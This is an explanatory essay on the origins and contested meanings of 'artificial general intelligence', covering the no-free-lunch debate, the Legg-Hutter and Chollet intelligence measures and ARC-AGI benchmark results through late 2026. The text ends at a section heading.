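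The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. The paper is mainly about machines that could build weapons, and copies of themselves, from individual molecules. Gubrud feared that rival countries with this technology would feel pressure to arm quickly and strike first. He thought advanced AI could have much the same effect by automating arms factories and armies.

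He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" by three conditions. The systems must

- rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed;
- be able to acquire, handle and reason with general knowledge;
- be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

Gubrud's examples of work that AGI could do included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He said the systems need not be "conscious", or have any other competence that their work doesn't require. He cared about whether they could replace people, who get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. His AGI was therefore defined by what a machine could do, whereas Searle's strong AI was a claim about having a mind.

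Gubrud's paper also linked AGI closely to superintelligence from the start. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote. He argued that a machine as clever as a person would never need rest and would have direct access to fast calculators and databases. Its owners could also copy it without having to educate each copy for twenty years.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel hadn't seen this paper when he helped popularize the term. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't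 love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. Wang says that work on the book started in 2001 and that it was published in 2006, a year later than Goertzel remembers.

Goertzel and Pennachin considered Kurzweil's phrase "strong AI" but avoided it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting name for a program like Deep Blue, and because "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy. Goertzel wrongly describes that meaning as Searle's hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. Searle used the term for a claim about running the right program, and he named that claim in order to attack it.

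The new name also recalled the *g* factor, psychologists' measure of general intelligence. Wang says the *g* factor inspired the concept, and Goertzel lists the connection among the name's strengths. The connection is loose, because *g* concerns differences between people, while the founders of AGI research were interested in an ability nearly all people share, that of applying one mind to many kinds of problem. Someone who scores low on an intelligence test can still cook, argue and learn a new job, and no machine in 2002 could do all three.

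### What the founders opposed and what they left open

The founders agreed most clearly in opposing AI's focus on specific problems. By the 1980s most AI researchers had turned to such problems and away from general thinking machines, and the ambition to build a general one had become disreputable. Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) that anyone who even mentioned the idea was taken for "a nutcase". About 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop in 2006. They and their colleagues started an annual conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009. They wanted to study intelligence as a whole, with learning, reasoning, perception and action in one system.

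They didn't agree on what that system should be. Wang sorts their projects by what each tries to reproduce: the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the ability to solve practical problems, a set of mental functions, or a general principle of rationality. He thinks the best way to achieve one of these goals is usually a poor way to achieve the others. For instance, a program that imitates human behaviour should make human mistakes in arithmetic, while a program built to solve problems should avoid them.

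In 2007, Wang and Goertzel wrote that an AGI need not be able to solve every problem, but should have "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". They made learning central without specifying how well or how quickly the system must learn. By that standard, a newborn baby has the right kind of intelligence, although it can't do any of the jobs on Gubrud's list. A system that could do all of those jobs but could never learn another would meet most of Gubrud's definition but not theirs.

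"Human-level AI" instead emphasises how well a machine performs compared with people. The founders of AGI research didn't think the human level had any special importance. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser, and he and others expected machines to pass it. It is a useful yardstick because everyone is familiar with people, but a machine will probably be far ahead of them at some tasks while still behind at others, so it may never be at the human level overall.

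### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of a machine far above the human level is older than any of these names except "artificial intelligence". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are, and could design machines better than itself. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

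Good didn't need to show that an ultraintelligent machine would be good at engineering, because his definition required it. But it doesn't follow that each improvement would make the next one easier. The difficulty of finding better designs might grow faster than the machines' ability to find them, and the explosion would then fizzle out.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. A collection of Good's quotations on organism.earth ends the sentence there, which leaves out the danger and makes it sound like a promise. An extract on Bookmate, an e-book site, includes the condition that follows, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

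### Six properties that people combine

People who talk about AGI may have any of six properties in mind:

- **Breadth:** the system can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks.
- **Human-level performance:** it does most of them at least as well as people do.
- **Learning:** it gets better through experience and can acquire new skills.
- **Autonomy:** it can pursue a goal for a long time without step-by-step instructions.
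- **Consciousness:** it has experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain.
- **Superintelligence:** it is far better than the best people in nearly every field.

Five examples show how easily these properties come apart.

| | Dog | Chess engine | Company | Language model of 2026 | Good's ultraintelligent machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Few human tasks | One task | Yes | Yes | Yes, by definition |
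| Human-level performance | No | Only at chess | Yes | At many tasks, but not all | Yes, by definition |
| Learning | Yes | Not during a game | Yes | Mostly in training; otherwise from what it has in front of it | Implied, since people learn |
| Autonomy | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the software around it | Not specified |
| Consciousness | Very probably | Almost certainly not | Its staff are conscious, but the company probably isn't | Disputed | Not specified |
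| Superintelligence | No | No, since it only plays chess | No, though it may lead in some fields | Not in nearly every field | Yes, by definition |

A dog learns, acts on its own and is very probably conscious, but nobody would call a robot with a dog's abilities an AGI. Searle suggested that people find it natural to credit dogs with minds because they can't otherwise make sense of a dog's behaviour, and because they can see that it is made of the same sort of stuff as they are, with eyes, a nose and skin. It may also be hard to make sense of a language model's conversation without supposing that the model understands, but the model has no body like ours. People who judge by behaviour will therefore disagree with people who judge by biology about whether it has a mind, even if they agree about everything it can do.

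A company is an awkward case because it can design aircraft, fight lawsuits, train its own staff and outlive its founders. It isn't an AGI, because its intelligence comes from people, but it shows that a system can have abilities that none of its members has. In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich, a Soviet writer, published a story in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they had together translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts such stories among the forerunners of the Chinese room, and they raise the same question of whether a system can understand something that none of its parts understands.

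Only superintelligence implies any of the other properties, since a machine far ahead of people in nearly every field must have both breadth and at least human-level performance. Breadth doesn't imply superintelligence, and neither settles whether a machine is conscious. The properties may still be connected in practice. For example, a machine that couldn't learn or work alone would struggle in most jobs. Good and Gubrud also both gave reasons to expect that machines as clever as people would quickly lead to cleverer ones, but that is a prediction about what would happen after someone built an AGI, and including it in the definition causes confusion.

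### How AGI merged with superintelligence

Musser's article appeared two weeks after OpenAI released its model Astra and suggested that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now use the term "AGI" either mean artificial superintelligence or are asking about something else, such as whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. By this account, superintelligence and consciousness have largely displaced generality, the property that gave AGI its name.

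Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of intelligence, much as Morris and colleagues did in their classification. He has a stake in this distinction because he has argued since 2023 that language models already count as AGI, which is much easier to defend if AGI means breadth alone. But Goertzel, who thinks current models still lack a creative spark, also distinguishes AGI from the superintelligence he expects to follow it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, puts more weight on learning. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the whole internet.

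The confusion matters because an announcement can be true in one sense of AGI and badly misleading in another. If a company says it has built AGI, meaning a system that can attempt most written tasks, some listeners will think it has built a machine that can outthink everyone. Others will think the company is claiming the machine is conscious and reject the announcement for that reason, although a system doesn't need to be conscious to attempt a wide range of tasks.

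### What the public takes AGI to mean

Survey evidence on this is thin and mostly indirect. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Asked what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. The question was about AI, not AGI, but the answers suggest that killer robots are no longer most people's main image of AI.

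*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) presents results from AIMS, a nationally representative US survey. In 2023, AIMS respondents said when they expected AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* gives the median answers as two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The survey didn't define these terms, so respondents had to rely on their own understanding of them.

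The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, takes the answers to mean that the typical adult expects AI to become general first and reach human and superhuman levels soon afterwards. That would be close to the view of the founders of AGI research. But people who had never heard the term may have guessed that "general" AI meant something ordinary, like the chatbots they had just started using. The figures for human-level AI and superintelligence are equal, perhaps because respondents expected one to follow the other almost at once, or perhaps because they did not distinguish between them.

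Not all specialists recognise the abbreviation. The blogger nablatheta, in *My hobby*, describes asking 38 people at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, in late 2024 what "AGI" stood for, and only 63 per cent knew. Wrong answers included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence". The sample was small and informal, and a researcher may work well on AI without knowing the term, but the result suggests that AGI was less central to the field than the companies' announcements implied.

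In mid-2025 nablatheta also paid for a poll that gave Americans a description of superhuman AI and asked whether it would ever be possible. A quarter said yes, and 35 per cent did when nablatheta repeated the question about six months later. The blog post presents these as the shares who think *AGI* is possible, although the question described superhuman AI, so it merges the two ideas in the way Agüera y Arcas complained about. The AIMS respondents had given a median estimate of only two years until AGI. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the comparison is rough, but Americans seem to have found "AGI" much easier to believe in when the question didn't describe it as superhuman.

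## Whether general intelligence means being good at everything

Some prominent researchers reject the term "artificial general intelligence" and argue that no intelligence, including our own, can be general. They often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no method is best at every problem. The theorem is correct, but it covers all possible problems, including a vast number that nobody will ever face.

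### The no-free-lunch theorem

The computer scientist David Wolpert proved a no free lunch theorem for learning from examples in 1996. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved others for programs that search for the best of many options. They showed that a program that does unusually well on one class of problems must do correspondingly badly on the rest. They later wrote more simply, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, that any two algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

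This average gives every possible problem the same weight. Suppose a program has to learn a rule that assigns yes or no to each of three inputs, A, B and C. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such rules. The program is given the answers for A and B, then guesses the answer for C. If both are yes, two rules remain, one that assigns yes to C and one that assigns no. Either guess is right for exactly one of them.

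The table compares two opposite strategies. Each cell gives the rule for which the strategy guesses correctly.

| Answers for A and B | Guess that C matches B | Guess that C is the opposite of B |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes, yes, **yes** | yes, yes, **no** |
| yes, no | yes, no, **no** | yes, no, **yes** |
| no, yes | no, yes, **yes** | no, yes, **no** |
| no, no | no, no, **no** | no, no, **yes** |
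| Rules guessed correctly | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

More experience doesn't help, because even after a thousand inputs that all had the answer yes, as many of the rules that fit those answers give no for the next input as give yes. Giving every rule the same weight amounts to assuming that a separate toss of a fair coin decided each answer, so earlier answers don't help predict later ones.

The theorem also applies to testing, where researchers usually choose the program that does best on examples they held back from training. Finadium's *"No Free Lunch" algos* summarises a later paper in which Wolpert says that choosing the *worst* program would work equally well, unless one assumes something about which problems are likely. Wolpert thinks the theorems matter because they also help to analyse cases where some problems are likelier than others. Every successful learner therefore depends on the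 world having some kind of order, but the theorem doesn't show that this order is missing.

### Octopuses and pocket chess computers

François Chollet used the theorem in a 2017 essay to argue against Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Chollet, who later proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, wrote that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence and that "we know this for a fact" from the theorem. He said an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human. He argued that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use the eight limbs, because it is built for hands that grab and a mouth that sucks. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for MIRI, quotes the essay at length.

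Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds a similar view. "There can never be a completely general intelligence," he says in an interview with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*). He thinks evolution gave people only the abilities that helped them survive. If human intelligence were general, he argues, a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at chess. Although he objects to the word "general", LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains.

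LeCun takes the theorem to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. Wolpert and Macready proved something slightly different, but simple counting supports his claim. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts must cover 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. A machine with a million bits of memory can be in at most 2^1,000,000 states, so it could store at most one in every 2^48,576 of these rules.

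However, nearly all the rules it couldn't store are lists of answers with no pattern. Being unable to memorise a million random answers is a limitation, but it hardly makes human intelligence narrow in any useful sense.

### Generality in a world with patterns

The impossibility argument also depends on the premise that a general intelligence must outperform other methods on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. Yudkowsky rejected this premise because the real world is far more orderly than a random choice of problems. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought it was "not a promising sign" to cite such a trivial result about the limits of AI.

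Yudkowsky illustrated his point with ways of predicting a sequence of heads and tails. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, starts without favouring either side and learns from the results. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a chance of heads equal to

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Under Laplace's rule, the probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 before any tosses and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. A person can also notice patterns in the order of the results, which the rule ignores.

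| What produces the sequence | Always 73 per cent heads | Laplace's rule | A person looking for patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time | Right from the start | Nearly right after a couple of hundred tosses | Can learn the frequency |
| A coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time | Stays wrong | Learns the frequency | Can learn the frequency |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Stays wrong | Settles on a one-third chance of heads | Can predict almost every result |
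| A fair coin | Stays wrong | Settles near 50 per cent | Can do no better than 50 per cent |

The fixed rule does slightly better on the one coin that suits it, but Laplace's rule handles more kinds of coin, and a person handles more kinds of sequence. It makes sense to call the person the most general of the three, even though no method can beat guessing on a fair coin.

People can work on the Moon, even though they didn't evolve there, because they can still use past experience to predict what will happen. Yudkowsky accepts that they would fail in a universe where past experience was no guide to the future. He also suspects that even if a human brain couldn't directly control an octopus's body, adults could learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

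A second impossibility argument doesn't depend on averages. For any program that predicts the next item in a sequence of heads and tails, someone can write a second program that runs the predictor and produces the opposite of each prediction. The predictor will be wrong every time, even though the second program is an ordinary one. No program can therefore succeed in every environment that a computer could generate. But the second program has to contain a working copy of the predictor, so the result is mainly a problem in environments that can compute the predictor's guesses in advance.

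A forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, calls such theorems uninteresting because an intelligence needs to do well only in most environments. "Most" has to mean most of the environments it is likely to meet, since most possible environments have no patterns. The post also suggests that generalising may be very hard for some other reason. Companies and people with computers are more general than unaided individuals, but they too have blind spots. Answering Chollet's argument therefore doesn't show that a general machine would be easy to build.

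### LeCun against Hassabis

The dispute became public in December 2025, when LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense" and that people's belief in their own generality is "simply an illusion". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he again used chess as evidence, saying that people are bad at it because they can't remember enough branches of the tree of possible moves.

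Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problems it learns from. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and today's large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

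LeCun and three colleagues answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, published in February 2026. They denied confusing the two ideas and argued that people have neither kind of intelligence. They wrote that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people's limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people.

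LeCun's side has the stronger argument about Turing machines. A programmable calculator with unlimited memory would also be a Turing machine, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Being able to run any program is very different from being able to learn any task. The opponent that always does the opposite of what a program predicts also shows that no single program can learn to predict everything computable, however much time it has.

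The chess example confuses breadth with skill. Carlsen's losses to computers show that machines play chess better than people do, but they don't show that people can learn only a few kinds of task. Carlsen could presumably also learn to cook or repair a bicycle.

The February paper also argues that breadth is wasteful. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so LeCun and his colleagues want separate AIs for predicting how proteins fold and for folding laundry. The argument is weaker if learning one task helps with another, and the paper acknowledges that this can happen when tasks share a structure, although unrelated tasks may interfere with each other. General-purpose language models now prove difficult theorems, write software and hold conversations, so in these fields at least, breadth hasn't prevented great skill. The paper's best reply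 is that some broad models send each input to specialised parts, which makes them partly a collection of specialists.

In place of AGI, LeCun and his colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could learn to beat people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks people can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns. Although they criticize generality, their goal is broader than many definitions of AGI. They exclude useless tasks but don't settle what makes a task useful. In doing so, they set aside the patternless problems on which the no-free-lunch theorem depends, much as Yudkowsky had done.

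### Legg and Hutter's measure

Excluding useless problems leaves open how much each of the others should count. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the best-known mathematical answer. Shane Legg is the researcher who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, the ideal agent that no real computer can run. They defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned the definition into a formula:

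Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row has low complexity, because a short program can print them. A long random string has high complexity.
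- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- **Σ** means adding up the results for all computable environments, and **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests treat 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

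Deep Blue scores very low by this measure, since it earns a high reward in only one fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Even a crude program that remembers which actions have earned rewards should score higher, because it can learn a little in a great many environments.

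They also replied briefly to critics who cited the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem assumes that every problem has equal weight, while their measure gives more weight to simple environments. That defeats the objection, but it replaces one assumption about the world with another. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

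Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't depend on how an agent works. They accept that a gigantic table of prepared responses, like Block's imaginary machine, would count as highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments. They wanted to measure what a machine can achieve, and considered understanding and consciousness relevant only if these affected its performance.

### Who decides what is simple

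The weights can also determine which of two agents scores higher. Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. A specialist earns 1 in A and 0 in the others, while a generalist earns 0.5 in each. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the specialist scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 and the generalist scores 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.4375.

| Weights of A, B and C | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
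| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.4375 |

The specialist, which can do only one thing, ranks higher with the first set of weights. Reversing the weights reverses the ranking, even though neither agent has changed.

In the full measure, each environment's weight depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language in which its shortest program is written. A game may take two lines in a language with a built-in command for it and two pages in another. Legg and Hutter knew this but considered complexity "nearly independent" of the choice, because any general-purpose machine can imitate any other by running a translation program. Changing machines therefore lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translation program, and they expected the difference to be small for reasonable machines.

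Small differences in length can still change the weight a lot, because each extra bit halves it. In the example, two extra bits reduce A's weight from 1/2 to 1/8. Ten extra bits divide a weight by 1,024.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved how serious the problem is, though Hutter had helped to create the measure they were criticising. Suppose AIXI, set up for one reference machine, begins with a certain action. Someone can design an environment that permanently gives no reward after that first action and the maximum reward after any other. On a reference machine where this environment has an extremely short program, it gets almost all the weight, so AIXI scores close to 0 and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1.

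Leike and Hutter also proved that any strategy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. They concluded that scores on the measure are "entirely subjective".

The choice of starting assumption matters less for a program that only predicts. It sees the outcome whatever it guesses, so a bad assumption causes a limited number of mistakes. But a program that chooses actions may never find out that it was wrong. If it starts out convinced that leaving its usual path leads to disaster, it stays on the path and never tests the belief.

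Legg and Hutter could object that these reference machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the standard. The proofs show that the formula doesn't determine which machine to use, though they don't show that every reasonable choice would give absurd rankings.

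Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate the exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and when one of those is still running after a long time, there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. They developed an approximation instead, and researchers can also use a version of complexity that takes running time into account.

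### The generality that survives

The impossibility arguments affect some meanings of "general" far more than others.

| What "general" means | Do the arguments rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Better than other methods on an equal average of all possible problems | Yes, by the no-free-lunch theorem |
| Successful in every environment a computer could generate | Yes, for any program, because another program can always do the opposite of what it predicts |
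| A high average score when simpler environments count for more | No, but the ranking depends on the reference machine |
| Able to do, or learn to do, most intellectual tasks that people can | No |

Wang observed that no AGI researcher has proposed solving all problems, so the first two meanings describe a goal that hardly anyone has. The last meaning is close to how most people use the term. A theorem that ruled it out would also have to rule out people, who already do and learn these tasks, whether or not we call their intelligence general.

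In everyday use, "general" means broad for some purpose. A general practitioner doesn't perform brain surgery, and the title doesn't mislead patients. LeCun and his colleagues could still object to the word, but anyone who calls a machine general can say which tasks they have in mind. How broad and how skilled a single machine can be then has to be settled by testing, since the theorem sets no limit on either for the tasks people care about.

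## Tests and scales for general intelligence

To test whether a machine is general, someone has to choose the tasks, the people to compare it with and the passing score. Researchers have made these choices very differently. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists more than a dozen proposals and concludes that no test is generally accepted.

### Jobs and coffee

In 2005 Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test. AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, as well as ordinary workers who are good enough to keep those jobs. Researchers could measure progress by the share of jobs that machines could do to that standard. But the share could rise without any machine becoming general, because a thousand narrow programs could do a thousand jobs. Nilsson therefore wanted researchers to build systems that people could educate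 for many different jobs. The test also doesn't cover unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

The coffee test comes from a remark by Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple. A robot enters an unfamiliar home and has to make a cup of coffee, which means finding the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug. Nearly any adult could do it. The test requires sight, movement and common sense, but a robot trained in thousands of kitchens might pass it and be useless at everything else, while a system that could do every desk job would fail if it had no hands.

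Morris and colleagues raised a similar problem with five tasks proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which include cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, understanding a film and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Failing some of the tasks might mean that a system is not an AGI, but passing all five would not guarantee that it is.

### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet turned his idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills into a formula. Leaving out some technical detail, a system's score on one task is

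skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- **Skill** is how well the system ends up doing the task.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the final test goes beyond what the system and its developers had prepared for.
- **Priors** are the useful information about the task that the system has before it starts to learn.
- **Experience** is the useful new information it receives while learning.

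Chollet measures information by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 1,000 bits long, but someone who already has the untrained system needs only 400 bits to produce that program. The system's priors are then (1,000 − 400) ÷ 1,000 = 0.6.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8. One has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2. The other has priors of 0.6 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1. The second system needed less practice but gets half the score, because its designers built in more of the answer.

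A system's intelligence is its average score over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks people value more. Nobody can calculate it exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure.

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the range of tasks. They wanted one scale for every possible agent, while he thinks people can only judge intelligence over tasks that matter to people. He notes that human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one.

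### One puzzle, solved in words

Chollet's practical test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what people seem to be born knowing about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. They use no words or familiar symbols, so a large vocabulary doesn't help.

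In one of the public training puzzles, the first grid of each pair is three squares by three and the second is nine by nine. One small grid is black except for yellow squares at the top left, top right and bottom middle. A person might reason like this:

1. The large grid is three times as wide and three times as tall, so it divides into nine blocks the size of the small one.
2. Only the top-left, top-right and bottom-middle blocks contain any yellow. Those are the positions of the yellow squares in the small grid.
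3. Each of those blocks is a copy of the whole small grid.
4. The rule is therefore to replace every coloured square with a copy of the whole grid and every black square with an empty block. The other pairs, which have different colours and patterns, fit this rule too.
5. The new grid has orange squares at the left and right of the top row, the left and right of the middle row, and the left and middle of the bottom row. The answer has six copies of that pattern in the same six positions, or 36 orange squares out of 81.

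A solver can't look up a puzzle's rule and must learn it from only a few examples. But a correct answer may not show that the solver has learned a reusable skill. *PotARCin* (2026) investigates this possibility with closely related versions of the puzzles. The puzzles also don't test language, social understanding or any learning that takes longer than a few minutes.

### Three versions of ARC

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has published harder versions of the test as models have improved. The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained a challenge from 2019 to 2024, according to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind.

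ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. At launch, The Decoder reported that people had solved all 135 games and that no leading model had reached 1 per cent.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 (per cent) | ARC-AGI-3 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o3 | 3 | – |
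| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | 0.37 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | 100 |

The figures from July 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results* page. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported the o3 score, and ARC Prize reported the Claude Opus 4.5 score.

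People often misread the claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of these tests, which means only that at least one person solved each puzzle. On ARC-AGI-1, two people scored 97 and 98 per cent, and together they solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that between two and ten people tried each puzzle and at least two solved it. The average person got only about 60 per cent, so a model that scores 95 per cent is well ahead of the typical person.

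### Two setups for the same model

The ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that its developer built for this purpose.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent.

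The choice of harness can even reverse a ranking. GPT-6.2 ranks above Claude Fable 5.2 in the table, but its full score came from the adapted harness. On the standard one, GPT-6.2 got 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), while Claude Fable 5.2 got 79 per cent, as Mowshowitz reported the same month in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

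ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. There is also a case for the adapted harness, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and a model loses most of that memory in the standard harness. But the human players had no scratch pad for notes.

### What a full score leaves open

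ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. For ARC-AGI-3, it measured efficiency by the number of actions a player needed. It tested about 500 members of the public, who got one attempt at each game. For each level, it then took the median number of actions among those who finished. With the adapted harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI on this measure.

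This is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game quickly. It doesn't settle how intelligent Astra is by Chollet's definition, because counting actions measures experience within the game but not prior knowledge. Chollet wrote in 2019 that testers shouldn't use this kind of test on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes. Language models have learned from vast amounts of text, including descriptions of thousands of games.

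The result also depends on which costs are counted. Astra's highest-scoring run cost $18,817. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human player's brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results across the series, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

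ARC Prize warned from the start that a full score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was an AGI, and it repeated the warning after Astra's success. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Because the first warning came before any model did well, ARC Prize can't fairly be accused of changing its standard afterward. But it has not said what result would be enough, so a critic can reasonably ask whether any test in the series could show that a system was an AGI.

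### The grid in "Levels of AGI"

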